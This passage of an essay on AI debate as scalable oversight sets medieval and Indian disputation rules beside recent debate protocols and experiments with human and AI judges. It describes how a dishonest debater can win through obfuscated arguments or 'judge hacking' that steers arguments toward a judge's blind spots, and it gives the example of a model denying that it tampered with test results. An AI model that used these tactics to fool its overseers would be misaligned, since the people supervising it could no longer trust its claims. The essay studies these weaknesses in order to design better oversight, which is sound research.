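Cross-examination also increases what debate can settle in theory, from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. In an ordinary debate, Alice can adapt each answer to the questions Bob has already asked. A copy of Alice that remembers nothing can't do this, so its answers are like the pages of a book written in advance. The book can be far too long for anyone to read, but Bob can open it at any page.

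Burley's respondent would fail this test even if he played perfectly. If one copy of him heard "you are running" first and another heard "you are a man" first, they would contradict each other even though both followed the rules. Cross-examination needs answers that don't depend on the order of the questions, and Roger Swyneshed supplied rules for this in the early 1330s. He held that relevance depends only on the posited statement, so his respondent can ignore his earlier answers and always gives the same answer to the same proposal.

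But under Swyneshed's rules the respondent's answers can be inconsistent. Suppose the opponent posits "you are in Rome or you are running" to someone sitting in Oxford. The respondent concedes that statement when the opponent proposes it. He also concedes "you are not in Rome" and "you are not running", because both are irrelevant and true. The three statements cannot all be true. In this game a listener can infer from the contradiction that the posited statement is false. The contradiction appears only because the respondent answers honestly wherever the posited statement leaves him free to, whereas a liar would have avoided it by saying that he was running.

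Cross-examination can force a debater to be consistent, but a consistent story may still be false. Detectives question suspects separately because two people who want to tell the same lie have to agree on it beforehand. Copies of one model have the same training, so they will often give the same false answer to the same question without any arrangement. Cross-examination can also hurt honest debaters, because an honest model may answer an obscure or badly worded question differently when asked twice, and a dishonest opponent has an incentive to look for such questions.

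### An error that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found that, even with cross-examination, dishonest debaters in the OpenAI debates could often build obfuscated arguments. The researchers had no fix for this problem.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob can only pick steps at random. Checking k different steps finds the error with probability k/1,000, so ten checks give him a 1% chance, and he needs 500 for even odds. Many debate formats let him challenge only one step, so he loses 999 times out of 1,000 even though he is right that the argument fails.

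Long arguments are often untrustworthy. If each of the 1,000 steps is 99.9% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that they are all right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. But Bob can't ease his difficulty just by telling the judge this, because an honest debater sometimes needs a long argument too, and a judge who rejected them all would reject every long proof. The judge needs a way to tell which long arguments are sound.

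Factoring gives an example in which both debaters know for certain that there is an error. When two 300-digit primes are multiplied, the Miller-Rabin test quickly shows that the product isn't prime, but no known method can find the two factors in a reasonable time. Alice nevertheless claims that the product is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that none contains a factor. Bob picks a range, and she divides it into ten again. After about 300 rounds they reach a single candidate, and the judge finds that it doesn't divide the number. To win, Bob would have had to pick a range containing a factor every time, which amounts to factoring the number.

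In the debate about counting primes, Bob always knew which half of Alice's count was wrong because the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Real debaters will have limits, however capable they are, and a dishonest one can look for questions just beyond those limits. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help, since both debaters have it and the dishonest one chooses the argument.

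### Writing out every step

One response is to forbid arguments that the honest debater could not check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a little more computation than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs far less computation than the honest debater.

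They model a task as a list of instructions that sometimes calls for a human judgement, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. Nobody can inspect the workings of that judgement, so they treat it as a black box which takes a question and returns an answer. The basic protocol with cross-examination has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier steps it depends on.
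3. The judge reads only those steps and checks whether the disputed one follows. Alice wins if it does.

If Alice has cheated, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the instructions himself. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, whether the task has a thousand steps or a billion. In another version, without cross-examination, the debaters keep halving the dispute, as they did when counting primes, until one step is left.

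Complexity theorists have long known how a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of very hard facts, but the best-known theorems of this kind fail once the computation queries a black box. Competition between two debaters gets around this, because Bob can lead the judge straight to the place where a human answer decides the dispute. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which cites obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate, returns to single provers and extends some of the older methods to computations that query a black box. If these methods turn out to be practical, supervisors might need a second debater less often.

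The 2023 paper also has a version for judgements that vary from person to person. In its example, a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would call the study seriously flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it seriously flawed is close enough to 75%. When a step's outcome depends on chance, each debater contributes a random number and the sum decides the outcome, so neither can rig it.

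This version needs the final answer to be fairly insensitive to small shifts in human opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If the probability of a given human answer shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result shifts by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K², so a very sensitive procedure can need as many judgements to check this way as to check in full. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol come to roughly 20 million human judgements on the one disputed step. Those constants were presumably chosen to make the proof work, not to keep the number of judgements low, but they show that a constant number can still be very large.

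The main restriction is that Alice must produce an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. In the factoring example, she would have to write out a failed division for every possible factor, and she can't, so the trick doesn't work. But an honest debater also can no longer say "there is nothing wrong in this part, ask me if you doubt it". For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works and have an answer ready for any plausible objection. Very capable systems may also reach right answers in ways that can't be written up like this.

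### Putting odds on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Alice keep the shortcut but changes Bob's job. He only has to estimate how likely each part of her argument is to be true, rather than find the error, and she has to show where his estimates are wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob now wins.

The debate begins with Alice answering a yes-or-no question and Bob stating the probability that the answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

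1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the current claim would be true in that case.
5. Alice gains or loses points, and Bob's score moves the opposite way.
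6. Alice chooses one subclaim, and Bob's probability for it becomes the target of the next round.

Up to a scaling factor, her score for the round is

a(v − p),

where p is Bob's earlier probability for the current claim, v is 1 if the claim comes out true in the draw and 0 if it comes out false, and a is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". She therefore profits when Bob's estimates for the parts don't fit his estimate for the whole and she has predicted the direction of the mismatch. In the last round, human judgement supplies v. At the start she also earns a small reward for answering the original question in line with Bob's estimate.

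Now go back to the argument with 1,000 steps and one error that nobody can find. Bob states that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Every step is then 99.9% likely to be true, while the argument as a whole has no chance of being sound, so his estimates fit together. Suppose Alice picks a step for human judgement and says that 99.9% is too low. She gains 0.001 with probability 0.999 and loses 0.999 with probability 0.001. Her expected gain is

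0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

Saying "too high" does no better. She can profit only if she knows something about where the error is that Bob's probabilities leave out.

The general theorem has two parts. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her expected reward low and needs computing power comparable to hers. If Alice is honest and has a suitable argument, she is guaranteed a reward whatever Bob does. He may lie for several rounds, but eventually he must either give an honest estimate that is inconsistent with his earlier ones or face human judgement. The stakes rise each round, so her gain at that point outweighs all her earlier losses.

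A suitable argument has to be *stable*. Suppose each subclaim's truth value is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, for every ε and every distribution of the errors. A low ρ means that the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on any one subclaim.

If 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, someone would have to overturn 100 of the 400 to destroy the majority. If they chose those 100 at random, each favourable study would have a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, and the majority would certainly be gone, so ρ is 1 ÷ ¼ = 4. For a proof with 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, because making one random step false gives each step only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, yet the proof certainly fails.

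Instability hurts the honest side. Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 1,000 steps, and Bob again claims that exactly one step is false but that he doesn't know which. Alice knows that every step is true, but whichever one she picks, Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.001. He can therefore cast complete doubt on a correct proof with almost no penalty. Designers can make this a losing strategy by raising the stakes of the last round, but the reward for a right answer then shrinks by comparison. With one layer of subclaims, that reward is 1/ρ² of the final stake. This is one sixteenth for the drug studies but one millionth for the proof, which would be almost impossible to detect in training.

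So the protocol rejects unstable arguments, whether they are sound or not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this errs on the side of safety, and that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many rough judgements. They suggest that debaters could submit computer-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims and keep this kind of debate for messier evidence. That seems sensible, although plenty of important arguments fall in between. For example, a single bad line of code is enough to falsify the claim that a piece of software contains no back door, even though the argument for that claim is not a mathematical proof.

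The theorem is also limited to averages over many questions, so it doesn't promise a correct verdict in any particular debate. It shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the proof constructs that strategy using the right answers, so real training would have to find one some other way. The bound on Bob's effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is about a billion with ten subclaims and hopelessly large with 1,000, so Alice would have to present a long argument in several layers of a few subclaims each. An early version of the paper also defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's authors found the error and corrected it in a revision dated July 2026.

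Bob's strategy in the proof depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. They also recommend giving the debaters different jobs, where one proposes and defends a solution and the other looks for flaws and judges how plausible the evidence is. Most experiments so far have used debaters who differ only in who speaks first. The medieval opponent and respondent had quite different tasks, as did Aristotle's questioner and answerer.

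### How much the judge has to read

A judge who needs only one step may still have to work to find it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. Their measure, *debate query complexity*, is the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no entries) that the judge must look at to be sure of deciding correctly. These bits can come from the question's input or from what the debaters have written.

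Picture the task as a circuit made of s simple logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then three more: the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

log₂(s) + 3.

A circuit with a million gates needs about 23 bits, and one with a trillion needs about 43.

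No protocol can do much better when the answer depends on every part of the input. A judge who reads ℓ bits, using each one to decide where to look next, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different places across all possible debates. The judge must be able to reach all n input bits, because any of them might decide the answer, so ℓ must be at least log₂(n), or about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most a few bits. The main theorem is that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE. These include every problem that efficient debate can settle in this model.

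The result is encouraging because the judge has to read so little, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. For an argument with 1,000 steps, the judge would read about 13 bits. That is enough to reach the right verdict if Bob knows where the error is, but if he is guessing, the judge reads the same 13 bits and reaches the wrong verdict 999 times in 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters have realistic limits, and whether the judge could read as little in debates between actual language models.

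Bits are also an odd measure of human effort. The theorem reduces the number of places where the judge has to look, but it doesn't make what is there easier to understand. Checking a logic gate takes almost no time, whereas deciding whether a clinical trial has a serious flaw can take an expert all day, and in some fields the smallest step anybody can state may still be too hard for the judge.

### Commitments that lead somewhere

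These protocols bind the debaters much as an obligatio bound its respondent. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice can't rewrite step 412 once Bob has pointed to it. Prover-estimator debate mostly binds Bob, who is held in the next round to the probability he gave a subclaim in the last. Machines may be easier to bind than people, since software can keep a perfect record and put the same question to a fresh copy of the debater at any time. Binding debaters this way doesn't require them to be about as clever as the judge, and a debater has no reputation to lose in an obligatio or in any of these protocols.

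But commitments are useful in these designs because they lead to a question that the judge can answer. The closest medieval rule is Burley's third, which required the respondent to answer according to the facts whenever his earlier commitments didn't settle the answer. An opponent who wanted to catch a liar, and not just test his logic, would do best to ask about facts that bear on the disputed claim and that the judge can verify independently. For example, if a model denies having tampered with test results, its story has to fit the file dates, the access logs and the output of a second run. Each of these facts rules out some of the stories it could have told. A story that doesn't fit is strong evidence that something is wrong, but a story that fits is only weak evidence of honesty, because a capable liar may have allowed for all of these facts.

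Anyone who knew the rules and the facts could tell whether the respondent in an obligatio had made a mistake. The outcome of an AI debate, however, may depend on the judge's final decision about a single step. If the judge predictably misjudges steps of a certain kind, a debater can win by steering the argument towards one of them.

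## The master's verdict and judges weaker than the debaters

Medieval universities also held disputations on questions that people wanted answered, such as whether one person can teach another. The presiding master ended these with a ruling called the *determination*. AI debate also ends with a ruling, but from a judge who may understand the subject less well than either debater.

### How a master determined a question

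In a thirteenth-century faculty of theology, a master announced a question and held a disputation on it before his students and other members of the university. People in the audience raised objections, and a bachelor, an advanced student working under the master, answered them as respondent. Later, usually on another day, the master went over the arguments. He stated his own answer, gave his reasons, and replied one by one to the arguments on the other side.

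Thomas Aquinas's *Disputed Questions on Truth*, from the 1250s, keeps this order in writing. One objection in the question about teaching is that a teacher can only show a pupil signs, such as words. If the pupil already knows what the signs stand for, he learns nothing from them, and if he doesn't, they mean nothing to him. Aquinas answers that a teacher works like a doctor, who helps the body heal itself. The pupil already knows some basic principles, and the teacher leads him on from them by steps that the pupil's own reason can take.

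Aquinas thought a master's determination should teach in the same way. He wrote elsewhere that if a master settles a question only by quoting authorities, his listeners will be certain of the answer but will have understood nothing and will go away empty.

The master was normally the most competent person in the room. He was not neutral, since he had chosen the question, often held known views on it, and had trained the respondent. The practice relied more on his knowledge than on his impartiality. If both sides argued badly, he could reject their arguments and supply a better one, or point out that the question was ambiguous. His answer could therefore be right even when the disputation had gone badly, so the success of scholastic disputation is little evidence that debate will lead a judge weaker than the debaters to the truth.

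A weaker judge could still reply to every argument on the losing side, as the master had to. Writing the replies wouldn't give the judge new knowledge, but they would show whether the judge had tested an objection or only believed the more confident speaker. That difference seemed to matter in the experiments with code and puzzles.

### Socrates refuses an umpire

Plato had already considered a judge who knows less than the speakers. In his dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates argues with Protagoras, a famous paid teacher, in front of a crowd of guests. Protagoras likes to make long speeches, but Socrates wants short answers and gets up to leave. Hippias, another teacher, suggests choosing an umpire to keep the speeches to a reasonable length.

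Socrates objects (338b–c) that no suitable umpire exists. If the umpire is inferior to the speakers, the worse would be supervising the better, which isn't right. If he is their equal, he will do just what they would do, so choosing him would be pointless. He would therefore have to be their superior, but Socrates says that nobody could find a man wiser than Protagoras, and that it would be an insult to choose someone who isn't wiser and pretend that he is. Socrates proposes instead that he and Protagoras take turns asking and answering questions. If Protagoras won't answer properly, the guests can join Socrates in asking him not to spoil the discussion, so they will all supervise together.

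Hippias wanted someone to control the length of speeches, not to decide who was right, and Socrates may not have been entirely serious about Protagoras's wisdom. But Socrates's objection to an inferior supervisor applies more strongly to a judge, because reaching a verdict takes more understanding than timekeeping. Socrates also doesn't explain why having all the guests supervise would be better than having one, since they are all inferior to Protagoras if he is wiser than anyone else they could choose.

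### People judging a stronger model

Carro and colleagues directly tested judges weaker than the debaters. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and lab-grown embryo models, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. For each pair, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true statement and another defended the false one. The debaters had three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn, and both wrote at the same time in each round.

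The human judges were 507 people recruited online across five experiments. Each took part in only one session. They chose a statement and said how confident they were, read the debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. About half began with a correct general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, and the other half began with a false one.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant increase. It fell from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy, but that change was not significant. In another experiment, people read a debate on one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% beforehand, but this difference could be due to chance.

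These percentages fit a rise from 38 to 53 correct answers among the 92 people in the debate group, and a fall from 41 to 39 among the 80 in the consultancy group. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may reflect an unlucky start. With groups this small, its final score is not clearly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's score. The result favours debate, but the evidence is weaker than a rise of 16 points suggests.

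People who were more confident were right more often. Among those who had read a debate, including some who went on to discuss it in groups, 61.3% were right. Among the 27.6% who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right. A supervisor could act only on confident verdicts and send the others for further checking, as long as the debaters hadn't learned to make judges confidently wrong.

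### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges that score below Claude Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks. The table shows results for six judges whose beliefs the experimenters had not tried to influence.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
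| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Five of these judges were still much more accurate after the debate than people were. They are weaker than the debaters, but their training data had probably included most of the relevant facts. A debate could give them little new information, and it could lead them to abandon correct answers. Consultancy also significantly reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.38% to 76.56%.

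In other runs, the experimenters instructed half the judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and half a false one. Debate then made Claude Sonnet 4 judges more extreme in both directions, moving them from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself somewhat better, rising from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with the false belief. The experimenters told judges to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so some may have been role-playing.

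A single scale of ability may not predict who judges debates well. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, summarises its experiments with code and puzzles in terms of a level of ability that a judge needs before debate can help. Carro and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. That would fit Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too close to the debaters, and Gemma-3-4B, which is far below them. It fits the human judges less well, since they probably had the largest gap in knowledge and still improved, but people and language models also differ in many other ways.

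The questions also limit what the experiment can show about superhuman debaters. They are hard because they depend on little-known facts rather than long or difficult reasoning, so the human judges' problem was closer to missing information than to being unable to follow an argument. No expert checked the statements. One supposedly true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but the ban covered only flights over land, and Concorde flew to New York for decades. A skilled debater arguing that the statement was false could have used this to strengthen their case.

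### Judges with strong opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong feelings. They took 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, and recruited 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o, with sources to cite, debated each claim for three rounds, and the judge could question them.

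Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions. In another 448 sessions, consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy among judges with mainstream views, but only 4.7 points higher among sceptics, a gap that could be due to chance.

Debate helped mostly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. When a judge started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong side, the judge switched to the wrong answer about half the time. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Even a judge who already holds the correct view may hold it for poor reasons, so an opponent who says "that study didn't measure what he claims" is still valuable.

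In both experiments, debate helped human judges and consultancy didn't, though the gain was smaller for COVID-19 claims. The results differed more for AI judges. Rahman and colleagues gave copies of GPT-4o the demographic details and opinions of their human judges. These copies were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also had this information. GPT-4o without it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. But GPT-4o was also the debater, so these results aren't evidence about judges weaker than the debaters.

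### Why a good average is not enough

A judge can score well on average without supervising the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined an earlier experiment in which people who could consult a language model answered factual questions better than either people or the model alone. They suggest that participants often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This works while the model is mostly right and honest, but it doesn't protect against a model that is wrong on exactly the questions people can't answer.

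In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers judge GPT-4's answers to questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. The freelancers could do research online, and afterwards they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers didn't test multi-turn debates, so their result is better evidence of how people check an expert than of whether an opponent would have helped.

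Averages also depend on who picks the questions. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps in arguments. Alice presents 20 correct steps, and Bob, who is dishonest, chooses one for the judge to examine. If the judge's mistakes are random, Bob's choice makes no difference and he wins 5% of the time. Now suppose the judge always makes the mistake on one kind of step and Bob knows which kind. He wins whenever at least one of the 20 steps is of that kind. If such steps turn up independently, the probability is

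1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The judge is 95% accurate in both cases. Training that rewards victories can teach Bob to look for the weakness without anybody telling him about it. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, describes debaters steering arguments towards the judge's blind spots, which researchers call judge hacking. Experiments with assigned statements can't measure judge hacking, because the debaters can't influence which statement the judge must finally decide on. For this reason, Carro and colleagues accept that their results are about average cases.

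### Assuming a limited number of unknown errors

A protocol might tolerate systematic errors if there are not too many of them. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that the human judge H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. If μ is a distribution that gives each question x its probability of coming up, the assumption is

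Pr(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

He leaves mistakes in known places to other remedies. For the unknown ones, he changes the debate so that Bob, the attacker, can overrule the judge. After seeing the question, Bob picks a class of questions that the judge might face. He can replace the judge's answer to any question in that class with any answer he likes. The class may cover at most a fraction ε of all questions, measured by μ.

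This protects against false claims because Bob can correct the judge. If Alice's claim is false and wins only because the judge makes mistakes, Bob can choose exactly those mistakes as his class and replace them with the right answers. By assumption, they make up no more than ε of the total, so they fit within his allowance.

An honest Alice can lose because Bob can also replace the judge's right answers with wrong ones. Suppose ε is 1% and her case that a program is safe depends on one judgement about how it stores encryption keys. If questions about encryption keys are less than 1% of all questions, Bob can overrule the judge on every one of them, and Alice loses unless she has other evidence that is enough without that judgement. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives any fraction ε of errors.

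Bob's class would usually be far too large to list, so Irving replaces the list with a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. For each question, the experimenters ask Cliff whether to reject the judge's answer, then reset his memory. They also ask him a random sample of questions to check that he isn't rejecting more than he is allowed. Cross-examination uses the same trick. But Cliff must have worked out in advance which judgements to distrust, which could be very hard.

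Choosing μ, the distribution of questions over which the judge's errors are measured, is a serious difficulty. Suppose people would be wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, or 10,000 in a million. Trained debaters might learn to reduce every dispute to one of those 10,000. The judge would then be wrong in every debate, even though the assumption still held for ordinary questions. Developers could instead measure errors over the questions that trained debaters actually bring to the judge, which they can find by running the debaters. But those questions may be very strange, and developers would still be assuming that people are right about nearly all of them.

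Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI alignment, asked how anyone would choose ε. Experiments can't measure the error rate on questions whose right answers nobody knows, and those are the questions people would most want help with.

Irving suggested two ways to set ε. Developers could sometimes pay for better answers, from larger teams of experts with more time, and see how often the ordinary answers differ from them. Or they could increase ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then reduce it a little. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It sets ε by how cautious the system can be while still doing useful work, and the judge's real error rate could easily be higher than that. The first option provides evidence about the error rate, but it misses any mistake that the experts make too.

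Dai also doubted that many true claims have arguments robust enough to win. He imagined a debate about one computer program, with a judge who can always say whether a program will eventually stop. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs. Bob could therefore overrule every relevant answer, and Alice would lose unless she could prove her claim without the judge. Real questions overlap more, so evidence on one often bears on another, but nobody has shown how much overlap Alice needs.

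Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that people's errors depend on whether they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. A fixed ε doesn't allow for a debater who makes the judge more error-prone during the debate.

### Replacing the judge with a jury

Socrates wanted all the guests to supervise, and Voudouris proposes something similar, in which a jury of people judges each debate. The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If three jurors are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

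3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The first term covers cases where exactly two are right, and the second covers cases where all three are. The same calculation for seven jurors gives the last column below.

| Each juror right | Majority of three right | Majority of seven right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% |

This fills the gap in Socrates's proposal only for questions that each guest is more likely to get right than wrong. On a question that tends to mislead people, a larger jury does worse than a single juror.

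A jury can therefore raise average accuracy and make judge hacking easier at the same time. Suppose each juror is right 70% of the time on four fifths of questions and 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, which are misleading. One juror is then right 60% of the time overall, and a majority vote of seven is right about 71% of the time. But on the misleading questions, the majority is right only about 3% of the time. A debater who can steer every argument to a misleading question would win 80% of the time against one juror and about 97% against seven.

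Juries of AI models have a further problem, which is that their errors are far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of jurors from the Qwen3 family on one benchmark, and of about 0.7 between those of MiniMax jurors. A correlation of 1 would mean that all the jurors make the same mistakes. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n votes with correlation ρ are worth

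n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Seven jurors with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.04 votes, and seven with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.35.

Mixing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that no jury that took the middle verdict of several judges did significantly better than the most accurate judge alone. One judge model, Jev, was confidently wrong on 83 questions, and the middle verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer on 82 of them. These judges were grading answers against written criteria, not hearing debates, but there is no obvious reason a debate would make their mistakes more varied.

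### Voting and talking it over

Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury. For people, they combined individual answers into group verdicts after the sessions. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. Both gains were significant, but the advantage of weighting was tiny, as the percentages fit 47 correct verdicts out of 72 with weighting and 45 without.

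Group discussion did not make people more accurate. In groups that talked for up to ten minutes after reading the debate, 63.0% of people were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When a person discussed the debate with two AI models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

The AI juries did worse. The experimenters gave each judge a general belief that was either true or false. Each panel had a majority of one, and half the panels started with a misled majority. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, ordinary voting after the debate was right 53.8% of the time and weighted voting 55.3%. Panels of seven were not significantly better. Requiring three copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels that started with a correct majority lost it.

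On three-judge panels made up of copies of one model, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges changed. On single-model panels, minority judges with the true belief abandoned a right answer more often than those with the false belief adopted one, even though the judges with the true belief had reported slightly more confidence.

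Discussion did help more varied panels of seven judges, drawn from five models and given different personal backgrounds. It raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minority judges who were wrong now gave in more often than those who were right. The experimenters changed the models and the backgrounds together, so we can't tell which helped. They also never tested voting with varied panels.

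A cautious developer would probably collect votes before any discussion and choose jurors who are unlikely to share mistakes. The developer could also require more than a bare majority to approve an answer. The Mishnah, a Jewish legal code from around 200 AD, had a similar rule for capital trials. According to *when consensus acquits*, a majority of one was enough to acquit, but conviction needed a majority of two, because a wrongful conviction was worse than a wrongful acquittal.

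Suppose five of seven independent jurors must approve an answer, and each juror is right 60% of the time. The jury approves a bad answer 9.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% under simple majority, but it also approves only 42.0% of good answers, compared with 71.0%. If a debater can steer the argument to a question that each juror gets right only 20% of the time, the jury still approves a bad answer 85% of the time.

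## Indian rules of defeat and arguments an audience cannot follow

Indian disputants also argued before an assembly, and Indian writers on debate cared a good deal about how much the assembly could follow. Their list of faults that lose a debate included speaking so that nobody understands, and they advised disputants on how to win in front of people who know very little. This advice matters for AI debate because any human audience might count as ignorant next to a superhuman debater.

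### Truth, victory and pure attack

The *Nyāya-sūtras* define vāda, jalpa and vitaṇḍā in three consecutive sentences (1.2.1–3), which Prets (2000), in *Theories of Debate, Proof and Counter-Proof in the Early Indian Dialectical Tradition*, translates and compares with the *Charaka Samhita*. In vāda, one side takes up a thesis and the other a counter-thesis. Each argues from accepted means of knowledge, such as perception and inference, without contradicting his own school's doctrines. Each also sets out his proof in five parts, as in this example from the *Charaka Samhita*:

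1. Proposition: the soul is eternal.
2. Reason: it has no origin.
3. Example: the ether.
4. Application: the ether has no origin and is eternal, and the soul is like it.
5. Conclusion: therefore the soul is eternal.

Jalpa has the same structure but also permits tricks such as quibbles. In a stock Sanskrit example, someone says that a boy has a new (*nava*) blanket, and his opponent takes *nava* in its other sense, "nine", and objects that the boy has only one.

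Doubly-efficient debate, an AI protocol, is close to vitaṇḍā, in which the attacker defends no thesis. One debater, Bob, proposes no answer and only has to name a wrong step. *Indian Logic Part 03*, a modern study, glosses vitaṇḍā as "empty objection-mongering", but that is too harsh for protocols like this one, because Bob's objection isn't empty if the judge can check the step.

### Twenty-two ways to lose

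A ground of defeat (*nigrahasthāna*) is a fault that makes a disputant lose the debate. The *Nyāya-sūtras* list 22 (5.2), and Chatterjee, in *Nyaya Theory of Knowledge*, traces all of them to misunderstanding or a lack of understanding. In Vidyabhusana's 1913 translation, *The Nyaya Sutras of Gotama*, they include "shifting the topic", "repetition" and "evasion". A disputant also loses if he leaves out one of the five parts of a proof, or if he gives more than one reason or example.

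*Indian Logic Part 03* dismisses several of these faults as "hardly a logical point", but people who know nothing about the subject can often notice them. A listener who doesn't know whether the soul is eternal can still tell that the speaker has started talking about something else.

Other grounds for defeat require a better judge. A disputant loses if he fails to point out a defect in his rival's case, or if he alleges a defect that isn't there. Developers would like to train an AI critic under both rules, which would discourage it from missing or inventing errors. But the judge has to know which defects are real, and when a critic misses one, the other debater is unlikely to mention a defect in its own case.

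In *Parley, Reason and Rejoinder*, Prets (2003) asks how an assembly could have decided if both sides had presented faultless proofs. Human disputants probably made enough mistakes that this mattered little. Two superhuman debaters might never shift the topic or leave out part of a proof, so the judge would have to decide who was right without any procedural fault to rule on.

### Who is to blame when somebody is lost

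A speaker commits the fault of unintelligibility (5.2.9) if neither the assembly nor the opponent understands him after he states his point three times. Vātsyāyana, the earliest commentator whose work survives, mentions words with double meanings, unfamiliar expressions and very fast speech, which a disputant might use to hide a weak case. The repetitions protect a good speaker from an inattentive listener.

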